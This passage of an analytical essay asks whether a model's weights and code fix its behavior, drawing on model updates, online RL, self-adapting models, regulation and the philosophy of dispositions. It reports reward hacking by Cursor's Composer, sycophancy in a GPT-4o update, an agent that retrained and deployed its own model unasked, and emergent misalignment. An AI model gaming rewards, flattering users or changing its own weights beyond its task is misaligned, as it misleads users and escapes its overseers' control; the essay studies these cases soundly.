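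| What happens | Who starts it | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company puts new weights behind an old name | Staff | Every few months | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 |
| A company keeps retraining on users' reactions | Staff, through a largely automatic process | Every few hours | Cursor's models for programmers |
| A model trains on what it has just read or done | The code, during use | After each document or task | SEAL, a research method from MIT |
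| An agent replaces the model it runs on | The agent | No schedule | A test by the AI lab Irregular, September 2026 |

### New weights under an old name

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the following year without changing the name. Each update involved new post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Someone who used GPT-4o throughout that year therefore used at least six sets of weights.

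OpenAI reversed one of these updates days after it finished rolling it out on Friday, April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous weights on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

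Post-training ends with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user describes a poor business plan and, to use invented numbers, the main training signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth as much as the main signal, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.68. If they count for four-fifths as much, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.22 to 1.12. The order reverses once the ratings' relative weight passes 0.6, so a modest change in the training recipe can change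 which reply is favored.

OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

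This is the company's own account, and it does not measure how much more sycophantic the model became. But it shows that the weights and code of March 2025 did not determine what "GPT-4o" would say to a user in late April. That depended on which buttons people had pressed and on the staff's decision to count those presses in a new way.

### Retraining on users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and, if confident enough, shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains this model by online reinforcement learning, with rewards from people using the live product.

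In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and the opportunity to make more.

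Cursor trains its Tab model, which handled over 400 million requests a day, on suggestions made by the current version. The training method uses them to estimate how a small change in the weights would alter the average reward. Once Cursor updates the weights, the old suggestions come from a different model, so the company has to release the new version and wait for people to use it. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per round in September 2025.

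Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. In that case, the higher acceptance rate came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, after testing it. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the earlier version's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

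The process also taught Composer two unwanted behaviors. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer began making such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that the editing rate was falling, Cursor changed the reward.

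Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with on real users than in simulated tests, because real users complain. That is plausible for tricks that annoy people, such as a broken tool call, but the argument is much less reassuring about flattery, which the users who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like.

### Why the update rule does not settle the later weights

Applying the update rule twice gives

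θ(2) = U(U(θ(0), D(0)), D(1)).

After t updates, the weights depend on θ(0), U and all the data from D(0) to D(t−1). If those data are people's reactions, most of them don't exist yet on release day. A company can't collect them all in advance, because people react to the model's outputs, and Thursday's outputs depend on Wednesday's update. Cursor's method makes this dependence explicit, since each round needs fresh reactions to the newest version.

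Suppose the refund agent samples at a temperature of 1, and its owner retrains it every night. The update raises the score for escalating by 0.2 if most of the customers whose cases it escalated that day were satisfied, and lowers it by 0.2 otherwise. The other scores stay the same. Two copies start with identical weights, the same update rule, and a 20% chance each of escalating the usual message.

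Copy A works for a company whose staff clear the queue within an hour. After six good nights, its score for escalating has risen from 1.35 to 2.55, and it escalates 46% of the time. Copy B's company is short of staff, so escalated customers wait for days and complain. After six bad nights, its score has fallen to 0.15, and it escalates 7% of the time. The copies now behave differently because of staffing, and neither θ(0) nor U contains any information about that.

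Someone who knows the rule could still work out every possible outcome in this example, because only the number of good nights matters and six nights allow just seven final scores. Real training uses too much data for anyone to do this. In each training round for Composer, Cursor distills billions of tokens from users' interactions into reward signals.

U usually changes too. OpenAI added a reward signal and then withdrew the result, and Cursor repaired its reward function twice after Composer learned to get around it. Staff made these repairs in response to behavior they had not foreseen, so no description of U written at release could have included them.

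### Learning during use

A model could also train on new material as it meets it. In 2025 researchers at MIT published a method for this called SEAL, short for self-adapting language models. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe two nested loops. The inner loop changes the weights:

- The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which the researchers call a self-edit.
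- The software trains the model on this text. It uses a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones, to keep each update cheap.
- The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, and the software tests which one improves its answers most, then trains the model to write more like it. Scoring each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because the software has to train and test a model every time.

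The researchers tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B with passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly without the passage.

| Training text | After one passage | After 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
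| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so most of the improvement came from restating the material. With a single passage, SEAL beat notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1 by less than one point.

A second experiment used ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The self-edit chose how to create more examples, for instance by rotating the originals, and which training settings to use. A model with 1 billion weights solved none of the puzzles from the examples alone. With self-edits, it succeeded in 20% of attempts before the outer loop and 72.5% afterwards. But these success rates come from five attempts at each of only eight puzzles, and the researchers had selected puzzles that this model could solve with the right training.

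As SEAL learned from one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. This is a mild form of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Each update starts from weights that earlier updates changed, so the order of a user's documents can affect the answers, much as the order of stored records did for memory systems.

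In SEAL, the model helps choose D(t) because it writes the text it trains on. The researchers still fixed the training procedure, and a person or program outside the system supplied the passages. If a model learned this way from its users' documents, its weights would change depending on what people uploaded.

### The newest methods, and whether anyone has shipped them

The most careful comparison so far is *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B four series of related tasks, 109 in all, such as repairing one code library or querying one database. They scored the agent's 16 attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so every score measures what earlier tasks had taught it.

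With no learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts, with a small adapter added to the original weights, raised this to 37.0%. Putting records of earlier attempts into the context, with the weights frozen, raised it to 49.4%. Doing both raised it to 51.6%. Each series ran in five different orders, which made little difference to the average.

In this experiment, a system learned more by keeping notes than by changing its weights, but other results differ. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that weight updates transferred better to later situations than notes did and caused less forgetting, though it tested only one adversarial task. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports that online reinforcement learning adapts best when facts change over time but is sensitive to noisy rewards, and users' reactions are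 noisy.

Google has published a series of designs for models that keep learning. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes a scheduled offline phase that moves recent information into long-term weights. According to Search Engine Journal, the model then trains on examples it generates itself and stores new facts in fresh weights so that they don't overwrite old ones. It learned a series of unfamiliar languages and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones. As of late October 2026, Google had not announced a product that used the method.

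As of the end of November 2026, no major developer appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights keep learning during use. At the start of the year, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that companies freeze the weights of their leading models at deployment, and that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. Later that year, a column in the Indian newspaper Mint still described the release of such a model as a matter of time, and suggested that worries about safety might be holding companies back.

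Smaller companies already sell something close to it. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person startup, offers a platform that retrains open models on feedback from a customer's applications. Its clients include the legal AI company Harvey. This resembles Cursor's approach more than SEAL's because people oversee the retraining.

It is hard to be sure that nobody has gone further, because a company can change the weights behind a name without announcing it.

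### Agents that change their own model

Companies now let agents maintain software, some of which contains a language model. In September 2026 the AI security lab Irregular reported a test in which a coding agent, built on one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, had to fix an application that was answering questions wrongly. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the agent trained a new version of the application's model and put it into service, though nobody had asked it to train or deploy anything. The agent ran on the same model, so it also replaced its own weights.

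Irregular designed the situation and kept it inside a secured environment, so the test shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it would. It is still an awkward case for the formula because the agent devised U during the job, whereas people designed U before it ran in the other three cases. κ supplied only the access that made this possible.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model combined with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It defines self-improvement as an update that the agent itself brings about. By that definition, an agent can improve itself by rewriting its instructions or by retraining its model, but only retraining changes the model's weights.

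A more direct experiment came from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, practice mathematics problems and a place to run programs, with ordinary training tools switched off. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, and nobody had independently repeated the result by late November.

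The experiment fits the determinacy premise surprisingly well. Each session began with the same weights, the model had no internet access, and its practice problems came from a fixed pool of 3,000. Everything that could influence the edit existed before the session began, so with a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic, θ(0) and the code would have determined the new weights too. The future behavior of an isolated model that edits its own weights can therefore be more fully determined in advance than that of Cursor's Tab model, which doesn't edit its own weights but is trained on users' reactions.

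### How far a small update can reach

Developers usually update a model to change one thing, and tests tend to focus on that change. Several results suggest that updates often affect other behavior too, so a small amount of new testing may not be enough for a new checkpoint.

The best-known example is from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), which retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a small set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as praise for AI control over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. So the wider behavior came partly from what the examples implied about the assistant's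 intentions, which a developer checking only the code in those examples might well miss.

Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a side effect from ordinary training, with no deliberately bad examples. One of their methods trains the model to imitate the answers it would give if it could see a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. On tasks in everyday applications, this lowered the agent's success rate from 57.7% to 44.8%. On database tasks the success rate hardly moved, from 28.5% to 27.8%, so a tester who looked only at that rate would have missed that the agent had become less likely to run a query before submitting its answer. On the last task of one series, the frozen model ran a query in all 16 attempts and the retrained one in only 10.

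The number of weights changed is a poor guide to the effect. The Rio Times also describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. That edit had the intended effect, but one of the same size could presumably do as much damage elsewhere.

An update can also carry information that nobody meant to include. Irregular planted six invented secrets in the data its coding agent used for training, and the new model could reproduce three of them, including an access key and a home address, without access to the data.

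These results don't establish that most small updates have wide effects. Researchers look for striking side effects and are more likely to publish when they find them. Cursor has also released many checkpoints with only modest reported changes. But a developer can't assume that a small, well-meant update has left behavior outside its target unchanged.

### What the law asks about planned changes

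Medical device regulators faced this problem before it arose with chatbots. In a 2019 discussion paper on machine-learning software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process. The agency's ordinary procedures suited locked algorithms because a significant change could require a new review.

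Under this definition, freezing a model's weights is not enough to lock it. A chatbot that samples at random can give different results for the same input, and one with persistent memory changes with use. The definition requires both repeatability and stability over time, but a language model can have one without the other.

In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, a plan should include a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must be specific enough to test, and the device must keep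 its intended use.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include software that judges people's creditworthiness but probably not an agent that handles refunds. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. Under the same paragraph, if a system continues to learn after it reaches the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will feed back into its later inputs.

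Both regimes leave D(t) open and put limits on what it can do. The rule becomes

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), D(t)) if the new weights pass the agreed tests, and θ(t) if they fail.

Suppose the refund agent's owner had agreed to keep the escalation rate between 10% and 30%. Copy A's first two good nights raise the rate to 27%. The third would take it to 32%, so the company rejects that update and every identical one after it. Copy B stops at 10.2% after four bad nights. As of release day, the possible range is then 10% to 27%, instead of 7% to 46% without the limits. The plan does not determine the later behavior, but it lets an official approve a range instead of a single checkpoint.

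A plan protects only against changes that its tests measure. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o would have passed a plan built on OpenAI's tests, because none of them measured sycophancy. A plan can limit the escalation rate only if someone anticipated that it might drift.

The column in Mint, written by a lawyer, proposes a different division of responsibility. It compares developers with electricity companies, whose liability ends at the customer's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further training, and businesses that train a model on their own work would be strictly liable for any harm. The proposal makes sense for a law firm that trains a private copy on its own opinions, but it fits Cursor and ChatGPT badly because their developers do the retraining and users may not know that their clicks contribute to it.

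### Is each checkpoint a new system?

A defender of the premise can reply that none of this refutes it, because the premise is about a particular θ. If OpenAI changes the weights, it has released another system with its own θ and its own function F. The two versions of GPT-4o behaved differently because they were different systems, and the duplicate test doesn't apply to systems whose weights differ.

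This reasoning is valid, and it works better here than it did for memory, because two checkpoints have different weights. Developers already track models by checkpoint, and any engineer investigating a fault would want to know which one produced it.

The drawback is that the premise now covers only very short periods. If Cursor replaces Composer every five hours, a test that takes a day describes a version that has already been replaced. People also rarely rely on a particular checkpoint. A hospital that buys a device, or a customer who asks ChatGPT for advice every week, relies on something that continues through updates. If "the system" means that continuing thing, its weights and code at release do not determine what it will do.

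*In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating released models, points out a practical difficulty with changing the weights after release. A released checkpoint gathers benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals, and each of these refers to one specific set of stored numbers. The paper proposes letting a model keep learning without changing the file that the company shipped. That might preserve the paperwork, but two copies could then have the same certified file and behave differently, so the file would no longer identify the system whose behavior the reviewers had checked.

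Whether a system counts as the same after its weights change depends on the purpose. An engineer tracing a fault needs the exact checkpoint, while a regulator with a change control plan can treat a series of checkpoints as one device as long as each passes the agreed tests. Ordinary users seem to apply an even looser standard. Many noticed within a weekend that GPT-4o had changed, but they saw this as a change to ChatGPT rather than its replacement by a different system.

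A company can at least make a system's past behavior reproducible by keeping every checkpoint. At one every five hours, that would be about 1,750 a year. If the refund agent denied a customer's claim in March and she complains in May, the company could load the weights used in March and rerun her case, provided it had also saved the context, the seed and the other inputs.

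## Which of these make behavior an open fact about the world?

In May, a company can rerun a claim it denied in March if somebody saved the inputs to the agent's reply. Every input has a value by then, although nobody knows what the rerun will show until it finishes. When the company released the agent, nobody knew what it would do with the claim for a different reason, which is that many of the inputs did not yet have values.

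### Three ways of not knowing

"Nobody knows what it will do" can describe three different situations.

A fact about a system's behavior can be uncomputed, meaning that the weights and code settle it but nobody has worked it out. Suppose the refund agent uses greedy decoding on batch-invariant kernels, and a tester wonders what its first response would be to a message that nobody has ever sent. θ and κ determine the answer, much as two long numbers determine their product, and anyone with the weights can find it by running the model once.

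A fact outside the model may determine the system's answer. For example, when a customer writes in, the order database may already show that the warehouse lost her parcel. A warehouse worker could know this, but studying the weights would not reveal it.

Or the answer may not be settled yet. Whether the warehouse will lose a parcel that nobody has ordered depends on chance and on choices people have yet to make, so the agent's response to that loss is also unsettled.

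Whether the agent will escalate a customer's case can pass through all three situations in a few days. Suppose the company releases the agent on Monday, the warehouse loses the customer's parcel on Wednesday, and she writes in on Thursday. On Monday, the answer is unsettled. By Wednesday night, the database shows a lost parcel, and this outside fact settles what the agent will find if she writes. On Thursday, once the agent has looked up the order, the record is in its context, and its next action is merely uncomputed until the server finishes running the model.

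A fact about a system's behavior is open if the weights and code at release do not settle it. They do settle the uncomputed facts, however hard those are to compute, so all the facts except those are open.

### Sorting the sources of variation

The duplicate test is whether two systems with identical weights and code could behave differently. If they could not, the weights and code fix the behavior, and we only need to compute it.

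A second step separates outside facts from unsettled ones. The tester imagines that the copies also have identical surroundings on release day, with the same chips, database and stored notes. If they must then act alike, the difference came from an outside fact that already existed. If they could still act differently, the difference was unsettled at release.

| Source | What differs between the copies | Can someone record and replay it? | Does it exist at release? | Situation |
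|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untried message, with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels | Nothing | No need; running the model is enough | Yes, as a consequence of θ and κ | Uncomputed |
| A seed that the code computes from the message | Nothing | No need | Yes, in the same sense | Uncomputed |
| A seed from the clock or operating system | One number | Yes | No | Unsettled |
| Physical noise for every draw | The list of draws | Yes, if the server saves every draw | No | Unsettled |
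| The batch, with ordinary kernels | Other people's requests | Yes, if the server logs every batch | No | Unsettled |
| The type of chip | The machine | Yes, while the chip and its libraries are available | Yes | Outside |
| Existing orders, web pages and notes | Their contents | Yes, by copying them | Yes | Outside |
| Later events and people's replies | What comes back to the agent | Yes, along the path the agent took | No | Unsettled |
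| Notes that the system writes later | The notes | Yes, with access to them | No | Unsettled |
| Later weights | Training data and staff decisions | Yes, if the company keeps every checkpoint | No | Unsettled |

An operator can make the batch row unnecessary by using repeatable arithmetic, which adds overhead. The table has no rows for templates, parsers and system prompts because they are part of κ.

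Engineers can replay nearly everything in the table, but most of it does not exist at release. This may help explain why the determinacy premise seems obvious to some people and wrong to others. Someone debugging an agent works on past runs, and with a full log a run looks like the output of a function. But whoever approves the agent before release needs the inputs to runs that haven't happened yet.

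Replay also works better for some sources than for others. A saved seed gives the same draws whatever message the agent receives, but a customer's saved reply answers only the question she was asked. If the developer changes the system prompt and the agent asks her something else, there is no record of what she would have said. A log therefore reproduces the path the agent took, but it may be useless for finding out what would have happened on a slightly different one.

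### The policy defense

In the strongest defense of the premise, θ and κ fix the system's policy rather than its actions. The policy assigns a probability to each next action for every possible history of inputs. According to this defense, the whole policy is fixed on release day, and seeds, batches, memories and web pages only select which entry the system reads.

The refund agent's probabilities at a temperature of 1, from the example of the two databases, make three such entries.

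| History so far | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "refund order please" | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| The same message, then a record of a lost parcel | 0.142 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.019 |
| The same message, then a record of a signed delivery | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.202 | 0.637 |

The second row was already there on release day, and it only becomes relevant when the warehouse loses a parcel.

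This defense has considerable merit. If, through some quirk of training, the agent tends to deny claims from people whose names contain an apostrophe, the flaw is there from the first day, even though months may pass before such a person writes in. The customer who exposes the flaw did not cause it, so it would be odd for the developer to say that it came from her. The defense also explains why testing works, since a tester who tries a history in March learns about an entry that customers may reach in June.

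But the policy gives less than a forecast. Suppose someone asks on release day how likely it is that a customer who sends this message will get a denial, either at once or right after a lookup. If q is the probability that the database shows a lost parcel, and it shows a signed delivery otherwise, the answer is

0.019 + 0.637 × [0.019q + 0.637(1 − q)] = 0.425 − 0.394q.

The probability is about 3% if every parcel goes missing and about 42% if none does. The weights and code fix this formula but don't contain a value for q. Sampling is easier for the defense to handle because the model determines the odds.

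### Adding inputs until the claim holds

Random sampling does the defense no harm, because the entries are already probabilities.

Batching also doesn't make behavior open if the operator has removed its effects. Otherwise, behavior is fixed only if the history includes other people's requests. Thinking Machines includes them when it calls a server deterministic.

The defense can cover memory and the environment if everything that has reached the agent counts as part of its history. This is natural within one conversation. It is less natural for an agent that keeps a tally of false claims, because the history behind its reply to customer 21 includes the first 20 customers, their order and what the agent did with each. The defense therefore replaces the original premise, that each prompt has one output, with the claim that each possible history has one output.

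For almost any output, there is also some history that leads a general-purpose model to produce it. For example, the model will usually repeat a false sentence word for word if a user asks it to. So we learn very little from finding that the policy contains an entry in which the model writes that sentence. We need to know how ordinary the history is, and that depends on the people who use the model.

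The defense fails when the weights change, because an update rewrites the entries themselves. To repair it, the defender has to make the update rule U part of the function:

P(next action at time t) = F(θ(0), κ, U, H(t)).

H(t) is everything that has reached the system by time t, including the data for each round of training. This covers an agent whose owner retrains it every night by a fixed rule, but not the systems at Cursor or OpenAI, where staff changed the training rules after seeing what the models did. To cover those systems, H(t) must also include staff decisions, and U must contain an instruction to install whatever the staff send.

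Even a server with no model on it can have behavior that is a fixed function of everything it has received. Suppose the server has a single instruction, to load whatever weights arrive and run them on whatever messages come in. If the staff send it a chatbot, it will chat, and if they send it a chess program, it will play chess. The function is the same in both cases, so knowing the function doesn't tell anyone which behavior to expect.

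Each rescue looks reasonable by itself, but each adds inputs that come from after the release, until the input includes everything in the world's future that will ever reach the system. Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites research on coin-flipping that found identical results when the researchers precisely controlled the starting conditions and excluded outside interference. The result of a toss is therefore nearly a function of the coin and how someone throws it, but the coin alone does not fix whether it will land heads.

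### Does "this model would do X" describe the model?

The statement "this model would deny the refund" might still describe something in the model itself, whatever happens around it. Philosophers have long argued over statements about what a thing would do, mostly using glasses and electrical wires as examples.

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Fragility is a disposition, a readiness to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes conventional dispositions, such as being fragile, from canonical ones, such as being disposed to break when struck, which specify the stimulus and the response. Words like "safe" and "sycophantic" are conventional in this sense, so people can agree that a model is safe while having different stimuli in mind.

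The simplest account of dispositions is that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it would respond to it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) rejects this account, following an earlier argument by C. B. Martin. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to the glass, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it strong, and it will not break. According to Lewis, the glass is still fragile because it is exactly like the other fragile glasses from the same production line.

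This reasoning relies on the principle that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that they depend on what a thing is like in itself. Exact internal duplicates that obey the same laws of nature "are disposed alike". Applied to AI systems, the principle would mean that every copy of a checkpoint running the same code has the same dispositions, whoever or whatever it works with.

A developer who is ready to change the weights resembles the sorcerer. Suppose the refund agent's owner monitors its messages and will swap in new weights as soon as it starts to deny a claim for a lost parcel, fast enough to stop the denial. On Lewis's view, the agent is still disposed to deny such claims, even though it would never finish denying one.

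Lewis's own account holds the relevant part of the thing fixed. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if someone struck it and it kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together cause it to break. B also has to include everything within the glass that contributes to the breaking. For a model, B would be something about its weights and code. By this standard, the GPT-4o of April 25, 2025 was disposed to flatter its users, and would have been even if OpenAI had planned to withdraw it at the first complaint. But Lewis only supposes that the weights stay fixed, so his account describes what the model would do if nobody changed it and doesn't predict whether somebody will.

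Lewis also considers Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but Lewis says the disposition to harm them belongs to the brother, not to Willie. Many deployed agents are in Willie's position. If a supervisor reviews every denial and reverses the wrong ones, the service will never wrongly deny a customer a refund. The company might take this for a trait of the agent, let the supervisor go, and be surprised when customers are wrongly denied refunds.

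Two copies of the agent with different databases pose a problem for Lewis's account. If both use greedy decoding and the message is the whole stimulus, the copy whose database shows a signed delivery would deny the claim, and the copy whose database shows a lost parcel would not. Read literally, the account then gives two duplicates different dispositions, contrary to Lewis's principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same tension with a glass wrapped in packing material, which would not break if struck, although its unwrapped duplicate would.

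Lewis avoids this problem by describing the stimulus more fully. He says that a poison is a substance disposed to kill if someone swallows it without its antidote. Similarly, both copies of the agent are disposed to deny a claim when the customer asks for a refund and the database shows a signed delivery. That disposition is a row of the policy, so Lewis's view supports the policy defense. But it does so only by including the surroundings in the stimulus, which the determinacy premise limited to the prompt.

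The philosophers Choi and Gundersen, who defend the simple account, say the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. An output filter run by another company is similar to the packing, since it blocks a bad reply without changing the weights. On their view, an agent behind such a filter is not disposed to give customers that reply. Lewis objected to this kind of answer because it makes a thing's dispositions depend on its surroundings.

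Jennifer McKitrick accepted that consequence for some dispositions, arguing in 2003, with a definition and six examples, that they are extrinsic, so two perfect duplicates could differ in them. The view is attractive in everyday cases, such as a key that can no longer open the front door once the owner changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. An AI agent may have many abilities of this kind. Whether the refund agent can pay out $5,000 depends on the permissions in the company's accounts, so identical copies at two companies will differ in this ability if only one company has granted the permissions.

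Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies that McKitrick's definition and all six examples fail, partly on the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions if it were alone in the universe. This is persuasive for a glass but less so for the key, since it is hard to see what it would mean for a key to be able to open the front door in a universe without doors. A refund agent alone in the universe could still have the row about signed deliveries, but it could hardly have the power to pay anybody.

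*Draft* (2010), an abstract for a paper on extrinsic dispositions, distinguishes the thesis that all dispositions are intrinsic from the thesis that all their causal bases are intrinsic. This allows a position between Lewis's and McKitrick's, on which the agent's power to pay out depends on its surroundings, but whatever in the agent helps to cause a payment lies entirely in its weights and code.

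On Lewis's view, "this model would do X" is true of every copy or of none, so approval of an agent can carry over to every copy of its checkpoint. But the statement is incomplete until it includes the relevant conditions, such as what the database shows. On McKitrick's view, the statement may be true of one company's copy and false of another's. The approval then applies to a particular deployment, and the agent's dispositions can change when the company edits a database, even if nobody changes the weights.

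Lewis's way of speaking is probably better for comparing models and tracing faults, because it separates what comes with the checkpoint from what doesn't. McKitrick's is closer to what a customer wants to know. Under either one, the weights and code alone don't determine what happens to her claim.

### Would a deterministic universe rescue the premise?

If the laws of nature allow only one possible future, then arguably nothing is unsettled. It would already have been true on Monday that the warehouse would lose the parcel on Wednesday and that the agent would escalate the claim on Thursday.

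As Hoefer defines it, determinism holds if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. "The way things are" has to cover the whole world. In his example, a stargazer called Mary decides to stay outside a little longer because the star Sirius has caught her eye. A complete description of the solar system a month earlier would not have fixed her decision, because the light that reached her eye was still outside the solar system.

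The same holds for the refund agent. Fixing what it does on Thursday from the state of things on Monday would require the state of everything whose influence could reach it in three days. At the speed of light, that is everything within about 78 billion kilometers, or some 17 times the distance from the Sun to Neptune. The weights and code are a tiny part of that region's contents. Determinism is the claim that the state of the whole region fixes the agent's action, while the determinacy premise is that the weights and code alone fix it.

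The duplicate test gives the same result even if the universe is deterministic. Two copies with identical weights and code can work for two companies, one that has lost the parcel in question and one that has delivered it. Determinism means that each copy has only one possible future, but the two futures can differ.

If determinism is true, nothing is strictly unsettled, and every source the table lists as unsettled is instead an outside fact, settled on release day by the state of the world. None of them becomes an uncomputed fact about the model. So whether "outside" and "unsettled" are distinct categories may depend on physics, but the distinction between those two and uncomputed facts does not.

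Whether the physical world is deterministic is far from settled. Hoefer points out that quantum mechanics, which many people take to refute determinism, has deterministic versions, including one by David Bohm that makes the same predictions as the standard version of the basic theory. Judging the determinacy premise does not require resolving this question.

A defender of the premise might look for a set of prior events, smaller than the whole world, that is enough to produce the action. Hoefer gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football starts on television. The start of the game is enough unless an asteroid is about to hit his house, or his phone is about to ring with terrible news, and the list of exceptions is endless. Likewise, the weights, the code and a customer's message are enough to produce an escalation unless the parcel turns up, the database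 goes down or the staff install another model.

In the physical theories Hoefer discusses, if the state of the world now fixes every later state, it generally fixes every earlier state too. The state of the world on Friday, including the customer's angry email, would then fix what the agent did on Thursday just as Monday's state did. Physical determinism therefore doesn't single out the model, or anything else in the world, as what fixes the agent's behavior.

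Some philosophers hold that a deterministic universe contains no real chances other than 0 and 1. The modest claim that the weights and code fix the odds doesn't require them to be wrong, because the software computes the 0.019 for an immediate denial and compares it with a draw, whether or not that number counts as a chance in their sense. Hoefer also describes accounts of natural law, including his own, that allow deterministic laws and stable statistical patterns to coexist.

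### The refund agent on release day

Suppose again that the company releases the agent on Monday and a customer writes "refund order please" on Thursday. The table shows what was already true of the agent on Monday. Each row covers one source, on the assumption that the others make no difference. The agent uses greedy decoding unless the row mentions sampling.

| Source | True on Monday | Not yet true on Monday |
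|---|---|---|
| None | Its first action would be to look up the order | Nothing was missing |
| Sampling at T = 1 | It had a 1.9% chance of denying the claim at once | That it would deny this customer's claim, or that it wouldn't |
| Batching, with ordinary kernels | It would almost certainly look up the order, which led by 1.15 | For a message with a lead of 0.01, which of the top two actions it would take |
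| Serving stack | The company had installed a certain template, router and system prompt | That the same ones would be in place on Thursday |
| Environment | After a lookup, it would escalate a lost parcel and deny a signed delivery | Which record it would find for a parcel still on its way |
| Memory | It would escalate with a tally of "4 of 4 false" and look up the order with "4 of 20 false" | Which tally it would have |
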